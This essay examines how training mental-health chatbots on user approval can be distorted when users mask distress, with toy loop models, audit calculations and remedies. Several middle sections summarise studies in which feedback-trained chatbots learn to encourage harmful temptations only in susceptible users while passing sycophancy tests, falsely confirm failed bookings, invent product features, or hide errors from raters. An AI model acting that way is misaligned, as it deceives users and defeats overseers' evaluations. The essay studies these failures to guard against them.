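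That would work only if the simulated patients masked their distress as real people do. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety test that uses simulated users, warns that models may fail to capture the shame of someone seeking help. It also notes that people are often more direct with chatbots than with human therapists, so copying the politeness of therapy clients could make simulated users mask too much. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), a simulated client voiced believable worries but lacked the ambiguity and resistance of real distress. Gong and colleagues found that clients' emotions in eight collections of synthetic conversations depended much less on what the counsellor had just done than they did in ESConv. If a simulated user improves regardless of what the chatbot writes, the reward can't teach the chatbot what helps.

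### Training on users' own outcomes

A therapy company could also train its chatbot on real users' outcomes, for example by rewarding conversations followed by a lower PHQ-9 score four weeks later. This would be closer to the purpose of support than rewarding a heart or a simulated mood. But the PHQ-9 is self-reported, so masking would directly affect the reward.

Suppose a company tries two styles of conversation. With the first, users' true scores fall by 3 points and masking adds half a point to the reported fall, making it 3.5. With the second, true scores fall by only 2.5 points, but users have grown attached to the chatbot and masking adds 1.5, so the reported fall is 4. Training would favour the second style because its reported improvement is half a point larger, even though it would leave users half a point worse off than the first.

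Asking users whether they have improved a month later, rather than at the end of a chat, might make them less likely to say yes out of courtesy. But the company then has to decide which of perhaps thirty conversations to credit for any improvement, and much else will have happened to the user in that month. If disappointed users drop out before then, the chatbot learns only from those who stayed.

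When a company says that it trains on outcomes, it could mean a thumbs-up, a mood rating that the chatbot asks for at the end of a chat, or a clinician's interview a month later. Users could hide distress in any of these, though a clinician can at least ask a follow-up question when a patient claims to be fine.

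## How agreeable replies and masked distress reinforce each other

A company that chooses between versions of a chatbot by asking users how much better they feel can choose the worse one. Suppose version A lowers users' distress by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and masking adds 0.1 to the improvement they report, for a total of 1.5. Version B lowers distress by only 1.2 points, but masking adds 0.6, so its users report an improvement of 1.8. The company releases version B, although version A helps people more.

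If users had masked by 0.6 points with both versions, they would have reported 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, and the company would have chosen correctly. Equal masking cancels out in a comparison, however large it is. Unequal masking reverses the ranking only when the worse version's lead in masking is larger than the better version's lead in benefit, as it is here (0.5 points against 0.2). If B's users had masked by 0.25 points, they would have reported 1.45, and A would have won. With the original masking, testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

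Companies usually try many versions, and the risk depends on how the versions differ. Suppose that benefit and masking vary independently across versions, each following a bell curve. If benefit has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and masking 0.1, about 90% of the top-rated version's lead over the average version will be real. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, only half will be. Selecting on users' reports should therefore work fairly well when some versions are much better than others, and is most likely to go wrong when they are about equally good and differ mainly in tone.

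### A loop in numbers

That mistake can happen once without leading to more. A loop would arise if agreeable replies made users mask more of their distress, and training on the resulting reports made the next version even more agreeable. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this would work.

Let m be average masking in points, and s the agreeableness of the chatbot's replies on a scale from 0 to 1:

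m = 0.2 + 0.5s

s = 0.2 + 0.8m

In the equation for m, users mask by 0.2 points even when the chatbot is completely blunt, and they mask more as its replies become more agreeable. In the equation for s, the chatbot's agreeableness is 0.2 without training on users' reports, and that training increases it more when users mask more.

If the company never trains on reports, s stays at 0.2 and m is 0.3. If it does, both rise for several rounds and then settle.

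| Round of training | Agreeableness (s) | Masking (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| After many rounds | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Each increase in masking is 0.4 times the previous one (0.5 × 0.8). Together, the increases raise masking from the original 0.3 points to 0.5, a factor of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

The multiplier rises steeply as the product of the two effects approaches 1. A product of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 1.1, but 0.9 gives 10. When the product reaches 1, the increases stop shrinking. With 2 in place of 0.8, for example, masking goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 and keeps rising, and with any larger number each step would be bigger than the last. Something outside the equations would have to stop the growth. A user whose distress is 7 can't understate it by more than 7 points, and people would probably notice a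 chatbot that agreed with everything, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

The 0.8 figure is based on the assumption that users give more false reassurance after agreeable replies than after plain ones. Without that difference, masking would not lead training to favor agreeable replies.

### Whether training on approval makes models agreeable

Early studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' opinions even before training on human feedback, and that this training neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy before the later stages of training.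 That same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Many researchers concluded that models learn to agree because raters like agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the conditions under which this should happen. Light training makes a model more sycophantic if its existing replies that agree with a false belief score higher on average than those that correct it. Heavy training depends more on the few highest-scoring replies, so a handful of flattering replies with very high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy. A model that almost always corrects the user will hardly change, because it writes few agreeing replies for training to reward.

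The researchers tested this with factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger set made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting for approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. Although corrections scored higher for most questions, a model trained on human feedback was more sycophantic over the whole set than the version before that training. A reward model may also have learned the correct answers to these questions, but it has no comparable information for judging whether a user who says she feels better really does.

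The usual explanation for sycophancy, that it comes from preference training, may be too simple. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. They measured how often the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often they sided with the user's opinion, and how far they protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Preference training, which uses choices between replies, raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. It lowered sycophancy or left it unchanged in the other five, and the average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points.

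Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the advice test, which is the closest to emotional support, a model called Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before developers tuned it on examples of good responses, 74.5% afterwards and 73.7% after preference training. However, larger models already shaped by people's preferences had written many of those examples. Approval may therefore have influenced the small models indirectly, and Yang and colleagues could not check this.

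Yao and colleagues found that different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Models deferred to a wrong answer suggested in the question even before developers had trained them to be assistants, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these early versions mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterward, while every later version gave way more often. The later training included example responses as well as preferences, so the result doesn't show that approval caused the change.

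Giving way to objections could matter a great deal in emotional support. A chatbot might ask whether a user is really all right, then drop the subject when she insists she is. If assistant training makes models back down over facts, it may do the same over feelings, although a model can't know a user's feelings as it can know a fact.

Raters' preference for agreement is also modest on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply was ahead by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. Agreement was often warranted. But the results varied widely by topic and dataset. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for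 comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to capture diverse values, favored the less agreeable one by 2.3. Such claims are common in conversations with support chatbots, so a developer's choice of raters could matter more than the decision to use raters at all.

Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The team had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

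The largest effect in their study came from placing a profile of the user directly before the user's message, which required no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A support system that remembers its users might therefore become more agreeable with them even if its developers never train it on user ratings.

These results suggest that an effect as strong as the 0.8 in the loop model would be unusual for ordinary preference training, but training on users' own reactions may be different. It probably contributed to the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, and it made the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on hearts noticeably more bubbly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers an untested conjecture about why. People who rate replies to their own messages may reward agreement more than outside raters do, because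 they share the belief that the chatbot is agreeing with. Anyone who rates their own support conversation is in this position.

### Approval won by harmful means

A chatbot can also learn to win users' approval in ways that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot already had safety training and at first almost never encouraged the temptation, but it learned to do so within a few rounds.

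The team then made only 2% of the users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy detected no change in this chatbot.

These users were programmed to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It shows that a chatbot will learn in training to identify such people, even if only a few exist. The users also weren't masking distress, since they liked what the chatbot told them. But a chatbot could exploit politeness as easily as gullibility. It could learn which users will say they feel better after a warm closing message, and offer real help only to those who won't. Average masking would then look small, even though most reports from the politest users would be false.

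Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This partly worked, but sometimes the chatbot learned a subtler tactic. When a booking tool kept failing, a chatbot trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, while one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip. A filter would probably do even less against masking, because a kind reply followed by "thanks, I feel better now" contains nothing harmful to remove.

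*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting them, or wrote all of a user's messages in a romance. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than conversations in general.

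Most of the flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users disliked these conversations, their ratings should have been lower than average.

Ratings fell well below average where users had acted on what Claude said and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted. But ratings stayed high where users had come to believe something false, and some users thanked Claude, presumably sincerely, for opening their eyes. Grateful users can therefore mislead a developer even if none of them is masking distress, and a system that eliminated masking would still need to check whether users were right to be grateful.

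Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which plays the same role as a reward model, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit these behaviors from a chatbot. Using it to select replies did not make the behaviors much more or less common. This suggests that the other things a preference model learns can partly offset users' enthusiasm for such replies, although this one did not reliably steer the chatbot away from harm.

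### What raters cannot see

Masked distress never appears in the transcript, which is a problem for anyone who trains a system on approval. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and scores the whole accordingly. Let G be the true value of what the system did and G_obs the value that the rater would expect from what is visible. Training on ratings maximises the average of G_obs, and the rater overestimates the system whenever G_obs exceeds G.

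Lang and colleagues prove that if the system with the best ratings is not truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly best system that doesn't get the top ratings. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the system more than the truly best one, which raises its rating. In overjustification, the system sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

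Versions A and B fit the definition of deceptive inflation. A rater who takes users at their word overestimates A by 0.1 points and B by 0.6, and prefers B. In the paper's own example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the person judging its work. If that person assumes a clean log means nothing went wrong, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In a support chat, the user's unspoken distress corresponds to the missing error message, except that the user hides it rather than the chatbot.

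A chatbot that keeps asking whether the user is calmer would be an example of overjustification. It would collect plenty of evidence that it was helping, but the questions would take up time it could have spent on the user's problem.

Raters can't solve this just by being suspicious. In another of the paper's examples, a rater doubts that a silent installation succeeded, so the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. A rater who discounted every "I feel better" could similarly teach a chatbot to press users for proof.

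A developer who knows exactly what the rater is missing can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four very simple simulations, and the assistant learned the best behavior in three. But if two outcomes look identical to the rater, the developer can't always tell from feedback alone which is better. When relieved users and users hiding distress type the same words, the developer needs information from outside the chat to tell them apart.

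### Whether agreeable replies increase masking

The loop also depends on agreeable replies making users mask more, and this link has the least evidence. There are plausible reasons to expect it. If the chatbot has just praised a user for coping well, she has to contradict it to say that she isn't. An agreeable chatbot is also more likely to accept "I'm fine" the first time she says it, so masking takes less effort.

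Related experiments haven't settled whether agreeable replies and masked distress reinforce each other. People stayed polite for longer with a chatbot that had a human face, and exaggerated their good deeds to one with a woman's face, but these findings concern the chatbot's appearance rather than its agreeableness. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' ratings of their mood. The ratings alone don't show whether cheerful replies improved those people's moods or made them reluctant to admit that they still felt low.

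The rival prediction is that warmth makes people more candid, because someone who expects acceptance has less to hide. The National Guard members who reported more symptoms to a sympathetic virtual interviewer than on a form fit this view. A trend in Sharma and colleagues' data also supports it weakly. Signs of vulnerability in rated conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. One explanation they give is that users had grown more comfortable disclosing vulnerability. Another is that a more vulnerable group had started to leave ratings.

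If warmth does increase candor, masking falls as the chatbot becomes more agreeable. Replacing the equation for masking with m = 0.4 − 0.5s still gives 0.3 points of masking when agreeableness is 0.2. Training then raises agreeableness to about 0.37, but masking falls to about 0.21. Each increase in agreeableness makes users franker, which leaves less false praise for the chatbot to learn from.

Both predictions could be right at different points in a conversation. Suppose a user's distress falls from 8 to 7. With a plain chatbot, she understates it by a point both times, so she reports 7 and then 6. With a warm one, she feels enough trust to report 8 at the start, but out of gratitude she understates her distress by 2 points at the end and reports 5. The warmth makes her first report more honest and her last one less honest, and both changes inflate her reported improvement, from 1 point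 to 3.

Warmth and agreement may also have opposite effects. A warm chatbot could encourage candor by gently asking a second time, whereas an agreeable one would let the matter drop. But developers may find it hard to get one without the other. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

The experiments on politeness toward computers showed small effects at most, so there is reason to doubt that agreeable replies change masking as much as the 0.5 in the model implies. If that number were 0.1, the product of the two effects would be 0.08 and the loop would increase masking by only about 9%. A runaway loop seems unlikely on this evidence. Mistakenly choosing version B over version A is a more realistic danger, because it requires only that users mask more with one version than with the other.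 A company can check for this by comparing what users tell each version with what they report through a separate channel that the chatbot neither runs nor appears to see.

### A related loop between chatbots and beliefs

Dohnány and colleagues propose a different loop, in which a chatbot and its user strengthen each other's beliefs. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a firmer version, which the chatbot takes as its starting point. They compare this to a folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

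To test whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia, researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. A one-point rise in the chatbot's message predicted a 0.374-point rise in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's message predicted a 0.450-point rise in the chatbot's.

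The product of those effects is about 0.17, which would mean a multiplier of 1.2 in the masking model. This is only a rough comparison, because each speaker's paranoia also tends to persist from one message to the next. The comparison also relies on language models instructed to play these parts, some of them deliberately paranoid. The authors acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common such spirals are.

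The belief loop needs no training because it happens within a conversation, whereas the masking loop runs from one version of a chatbot to the next. The belief loop should also be easier to notice, because a user who is becoming more paranoid writes increasingly paranoid messages, which software or a worried relative could spot, while a user who is masking more writes increasingly cheerful ones.

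Masking could still escalate within a single conversation in much the same way. A frightened user writes something brave, the chatbot congratulates her on her progress, and she finds it harder to admit that she is still frightened. Researchers could adapt the simulation to study how chatbots respond to masking by giving the simulated user a hidden distress score that doesn't match what it writes. They would need real users to learn whether the congratulations make people hide more of their distress.

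## Asking and scoring in ways that do not reward masking

A company can limit the harm from masking by asking about distress in ways that give users less reason to hide it, or by keeping polite answers out of training. Each remedy works against only some motives. For example, a form that the chatbot can't access removes the wish to please the chatbot, but a user who is ashamed of her drinking may still understate it there.

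### A separate channel

If users give false answers to please a chatbot, spare its feelings or end the chat, the obvious remedy is to have someone else ask. As the chat ends, a research team could text users a short form under the team's own name and tell them, truthfully, that the chatbot will not see their answers. This could also help users who fear what the chatbot does when it detects risk, as long as the form doesn't trigger the same response.

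Asking through a separate channel may make answers only slightly more candid on average. Experiments with older machines found that who or what asked the questions had little or no effect on the answers, and Reese and colleagues found that therapy clients gave similar ratings whether or not their therapist would see the results. A separate channel is more useful for checking whether users mask more with one version of a chatbot than with another.

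A second chatbot is only a partial substitute. CLUE, the automated interviewer that Liu and colleagues built to ask people about language models, asked follow-up questions in more than half of its sessions, which a form can't easily do. But it could read the conversation the user had just had with the chatbot, and sometimes referred to it. The interview also followed immediately in the same system, so users could reasonably have thought the chatbot and the interviewer were parts of one product.

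### An audit of two versions

Suppose a company is choosing between versions A and B from the earlier example, whose users report improvements of 1.5 and 1.8 points in the chat. To check for differential masking, it randomly assigns users to a version and to a channel, either the chat or a separate form, with 1,000 people in each of the four groups. Users rate themselves before and after the conversation, both times in their assigned channel. The timing must be the same in both channels, because if the separate form arrived the next morning, relief that had faded overnight would look like masking.

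| Average improvement | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the chat | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Reported in the separate channel | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap between channels | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The gap is 0.5 points larger for B. To see whether chance could explain this, suppose individual improvements have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of each average is 2.5/√1000, or about 0.079. The difference between the two gaps depends on four such averages, so its standard error is twice as large, about 0.158. The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or about 0.19 to 0.81, so the company can be fairly sure that B's users overstate their improvement in the chat more than A's users do, relative to what they report elsewhere.

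It can't yet be sure that A is better. A leads by 0.2 points in the separate channel, but the interval for that lead runs from about −0.02 to 0.42. The number of users per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.2 is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 0.2² ≈ 2,450

With 1,000 answers per version, the chance is only about 43%. The company should therefore stop treating B's lead in the chat as a reason to release B, and should collect about 1,450 more answers per version through the separate channel before choosing A.

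Detecting smaller differences in masking requires many more people. If B's gap were only 0.2 points larger than A's, the company would need about 4,900 people in each of the four groups. That is manageable for a company with millions of users but not for most university teams.

### Why the separate channel is not the truth either

The audit shows that answers depend on the channel, but not which answers are right. Users may assume that everything they type reaches the same company and so be just as polite on the form. Shame and self-deception also affect answers on forms. One therapy patient whom Di Malta and colleagues interviewed about symptom questionnaires complained that the result "reflects what I want my score to be". In a dissertation based on interviews with clients about a widely used rating scale they had just completed, Watson-Gaze (2017) notes that researchers know relatively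 little about how clients understand such scales.

Users could sometimes answer more honestly in the chat. A user who has just described a bad week in detail may find it easier to admit that she is still struggling than to tick a box on a form that strangers will read. One check would be to have trained interviewers assess a random sample of users from both channels, then see which group's earlier answers agree better with the assessments.

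People who never answer are a larger problem. Suppose that everyone who fills in the separate form is honest. With version A, half of the users improve by 2.4 points and half by 0.4, so the average is 1.4. With version B, half improve by 2.4 and half not at all, so the average is 1.2. Half of A's users answer the form regardless of how they feel, so their measured average is also 1.4. Among B's users, 60% of those who improved answer it but only 30% of those who didn't, because disappointed users tend to ignore the form. B's measured average is then 1.6, and B appears to be better even though nobody has masked anything. The overall response rates, 50% for A and 45% for B, are too similar to raise concern.

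Random assignment can't prevent this, because users decide whether to answer after they have used the chatbot. Those who don't answer may be doing worse. In *The Relationship Between Session-to-Session Change on a Therapeutic Alliance Measure and Outcome*, Mahon, Brown and Simon (2021) analysed 14,134 clients who finished therapy within five sessions and found that those who left the questions about their therapist blank had improved less, significantly so at the second and third sessions. A company can telephone a random sample of the people who didn't answer, or pay them to respond, and weight their answers to represent everyone who didn't answer. This is expensive, but a few hundred such answers may be more useful than thousands from people who were happy to reply.

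### Asking later

Asking later whether a conversation helped gives the user's gratitude time to fade. It also helps avoid mistaking reassurance for help, because what sounds reassuring at one in the morning may be useless the next day. A user's answer to "Do you feel better?" depends partly on whether she expects to cope, and a chatbot can raise that expectation without helping her cope.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with shopping advice. A simulated customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and positive for buying a suitable one, with a higher score if they hadn't overpaid.

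When the team trained the chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customers instead saw how their purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and utility rose, and the chatbot told them that no product was suitable. The team found the same benefit in a study with human participants.

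The method uses a language model to simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it, on the argument that the chatbot's sales talk can't influence the simulated result. That works for a television, since the model only has to look up whether the set has 8K resolution. It would work badly for a frightened woman before a hospital appointment, because the company would be replacing a polite report with the model's guess about whether she slept.

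The experiment is also about false hopes rather than courtesy, since the simulated customers believed what they had heard and had no wish to spare the chatbot's feelings. For emotional support, it mainly suggests asking about something that has happened since the chat. "Did you get to sleep that night?" has a more definite answer than "did our conversation help?" and doesn't ask the user to judge the helper. But the user may have slept well for reasons unrelated to the chat. Randomly assigning thousands of users to two versions of the system balances such reasons between the versions, but it can't show which reply helped.

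In Mahon and colleagues' data, clients rated their relationship with the therapist at the start of each session, thinking back to the previous one, because therapists were more willing to hand out one form than two. A chatbot could use the same simple delay by asking about the last conversation when a user returns, though it would get answers only from people who came back.

### Making "no better" an easy answer

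The question "Are you feeling any calmer?" encourages users to say yes. A more neutral version would be "Some people feel better after a chat like this, some feel about the same and some feel worse. Which is closest for you?" This wording is easy to adopt, should give fewer cues about which answer the company hopes for, and lets a user say "about the same" without seeming rude. However, it might suggest disappointment to someone who felt none, or users might notice the effort to be neutral and overcorrect. A company can randomly assign the two wordings, but if more people choose "about the same" with the new one, it still has to work out whether they are being more honest or following a different cue.

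Changing the words can also change what a question measures. Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, had an animated figure ask people eight questions about depression every day for two weeks. To make the interviews less monotonous, they used language models to write 178 alternative questions and kept 67 after a psychologist screened them. People found the varied questions less repetitive, and their scores still agreed with a standard depression questionnaire.

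However, that agreement was a correlation, which wouldn't reveal a constant bias. If everyone had understated their distress by two points on the new questions, the correlation would have been the same. Some of the new questions were also about different things. One replaced feeling worthless in the past seven days with feeling like a burden since the last conversation. A company that rewords its questions for one version of a chatbot should reword them for the other version too, or it won't be able to compare the two versions' averages.

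*Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots* (Bowman, Cooney and colleagues, 2024) found mixed reactions to politer check-ins, which designers might hope would get more honest answers. In the study, 39 young adults each recorded a mood with three chatbots. One was blunt, another was formal and apologetic and opened with "sorry to bother you", and the third was warm and personal and told people it was great to see them.

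On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their ability to express themselves 5.0 with the warm chatbot, 4.4 with the apologetic one and 3.9 with the blunt one. They also liked and trusted the warm one most. The apologetic chatbot did not score significantly better than the blunt one on any of nine questions. Many people found it condescending, particularly when it said that answering "wasn't too hard". One participant pointed out how bad this would sound to somebody who had just described a terrible day.

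The warm chatbot made some people suspicious. When it said that an answer would be helpful for it to know, one participant objected, "What are you doing with my data?" Describing an answer as helpful to the chatbot also makes answering a favour, and asking for favours can bias answers. A check-in can be friendly without suggesting that the chatbot needs something from the user.

To avoid upsetting anyone, Bowman and colleagues gave people mildly pleasant imaginary situations to report, such as meeting friends after work. Their results can't show which chatbot someone in distress would be honest with, because the participants had nothing to mask and people who feel able to express themselves may still not be candid.

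### Asking what went wrong

Some therapists have stopped asking whether a session helped. In *Preventing Psychotherapy Dropouts with Client Feedback*, Tony Rousmaniere recalls that when he ended sessions by asking "Was that ok?", clients said it was great or that they were really feeling better. He began using a paper form and, when clients gave him top marks, asked for one or two specific things he could do better. One client told him he understood her thirty percent of the time. She also said he had cut her off when she mentioned a cousin. He didn't remember doing this, but a video of the session confirmed it.

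This question makes criticism the polite answer, since a client with no complaint fails to help. Rousmaniere's dropout rate fell from 37% in 2010 to 18% in 2011, but he had no control group and was a new therapist gaining experience, so the form may have contributed little to the fall. His account is better evidence that people will criticise a helper to his face if he convinces them he wants to know.

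Larger datasets support his distrust of perfect scores. Most clients in Mahon and colleagues' data gave very high ratings, but those who gave perfect ratings at every session did not have the best outcomes. Clients whose ratings rose from one session to the next improved more. This may be because clients who criticised their therapist early got better help as a result, or because people who are getting better become fonder of their therapist.

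Therapists have also learned that collecting feedback isn't enough. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on therapists who regularly receive clients' questionnaire scores. In the largest meta-analysis, of 58 studies, this feedback reduced symptoms by a further 0.15 standard deviations and made clients slightly less likely to drop out. Part of that small reduction in symptoms may be masking, because most studies measured success with the same answers that therapists saw. Benefits were somewhat larger for clients who were doing badly, especially when therapists also got tools for solving the problem. A warning without such tools could demoralise therapists.

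*Beyond Measures and Monitoring*, by Miller, Hubble and colleagues, describes a study in which half of the therapists admitted they did not use the feedback at all. In another study, the most effective therapists reported more often than others that clients' feedback had surprised them. A chatbot that asks what went wrong but changes nothing would probably teach users that the question is a formality, and they would go back to polite answers.

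The same applies to training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in two public collections of chats. Praise was rare, and in one collection many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it for complying. Complaints were much more common and usually contained more information, for example that an answer was too short.

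The team had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies to address the complaints, then trained another model on the rewrites. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Scoring was part of the problem. A reward model scored the rewritten reply above one written from scratch 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. If a user says that breathing exercises make her panic, a reward model that isn't given this information may score a reply lower for leaving them out.

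Asking users to name a chatbot's faults doesn't measure how much they improved. Users may also invent a harmless fault just to have an answer, such as saying the replies were a little long. Their answers are therefore more useful for fixing a chatbot than for ranking two versions of it.

### Indirect questions and outside evidence

Survey researchers sometimes hide individual answers even from themselves. In one method, each user privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, she ticks "no better" whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody who sees a "no better" can tell whether she meant it. If 65% of users tick it, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of users are no better.

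This method targets fear, embarrassment and the wish to please, because an honest "no better" no longer exposes anyone. It can't correct self-deception. In this example, the company would need about four times as many users to get the same precision as with a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The company could use the answers to compare whole versions, but not to score particular replies. A coin-flipping game is also a strange thing to offer somebody who is upset, so it would fit a later survey better than the end of a chat. Nobody seems to have tested it with support chatbots.

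A company could instead look for evidence that doesn't depend on the user's word, such as a clinician's assessment, a relative's impression or sleep data from her phone. This could catch self-deception as well as politeness. But outside observers are often worse informed than the person they observe. De Jong and colleagues describe a study in which therapists who had talked with their 550 patients for hours predicted that 3 would get worse, and 40 did.

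Behavioural measures are also ambiguous. A user who stops opening the app may have recovered, given up or found a human therapist. Poor sleep may be due to a new baby. These measures are most useful when self-reports and behaviour conflict for many users at once, because the company then has a reason to interview some of them.

### Keeping courtesy out of the reward

If a company can't get better answers, it can still avoid rewarding the least reliable ones. The clearest example is what users say at goodbye. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a training method in which a language model classifies the user's latest message in each conversation as positive or negative feedback. The model's instructions list "good, yes, correct, okay" as frequent signs of positive feedback, along with moving on to the next stage. This makes sense when a user is giving a machine instructions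 for a task, but in a support chat, "okay, thanks" may only mean that the user wants to end the conversation.

The simplest fix is to leave the user's closing messages out of the score. This loses some information, since people who feel real relief often express it at the end. Software will also miss some goodbyes. If training still rewards expressions of relief earlier in the conversation, the chatbot may learn to prompt them sooner.

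Filtering training data can have little effect. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart score penalised justified refusals, so they used a small classifier to remove misleading examples, but the bias hardly changed. They relied instead on a separate safety reward and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, though the chatbot still picked up its habit of saying goodbye.

If the company rewards a weighted sum of the improvement reported in the chat and in the separate channel, inflated chat ratings can make up for a smaller benefit. With equal weights, version A scores (1.5 + 1.4)/2 = 1.45 and version B scores (1.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.50, so B still wins even though it helps users less. A wins only if the separate channel has more than 60% of the weight, and the company couldn't choose that weight with confidence unless it already knew which version helped more.

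The company could avoid this trade by setting a floor, so that no version may be released if its average in the separate channel is below 1.3, however well it does in the chat. B would fail, since its average is 1.2. The rule needs enough data, because with 1,000 users the 95% interval for B's average is about 1.05 to 1.35, which includes the floor. The rule also does not work if both measures share a bias. If users are as polite to the research team as they are to the chatbot, B could pass both tests.

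The company should also avoid training directly on the separate channel. A chatbot rewarded for good survey results could learn to mention the survey and tell users that a kind answer would mean a lot, as some drivers and shop assistants do. The survey would then no longer be independent of the chatbot.

### Disbelieving a user and not training on her words

Doubting users who say they feel better may seem disrespectful. Adults are usually trusted to say how they feel, and a company that treats "I feel better" as a probable white lie is claiming to know better. Checking a user's answer can also be invasive, because it usually means collecting more information about someone who came for help. The participant who asked what the chatbot was doing with her data had been asked only about an imaginary pleasant day. Di Malta and colleagues cite evidence that questionnaires can make therapy patients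 suspicious of the people providing their care.

A company can decline to train on a user's statement without disbelieving it, which weakens the charge of disrespect. If training rewards a chatbot for users' thanks, it will learn to seek thanks, even if every user who thanked it was sincere. The audit isn't an accusation against any user either, because it estimates an average difference between groups and can't identify which users masked.

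The privacy concern is stronger, but it applies to some remedies more than others. Ignoring goodbyes requires no new data, and neutral wording requires only the user's answer. Tracking her sleep or asking her relatives requires a great deal of data and could make her more guarded if she found out. Software that supposedly detects hidden distress in her typing would be worse still, because it would cast doubt on her own account and could easily be wrong. A company would need a very good reason to use any of these last three methods without her explicit agreement.

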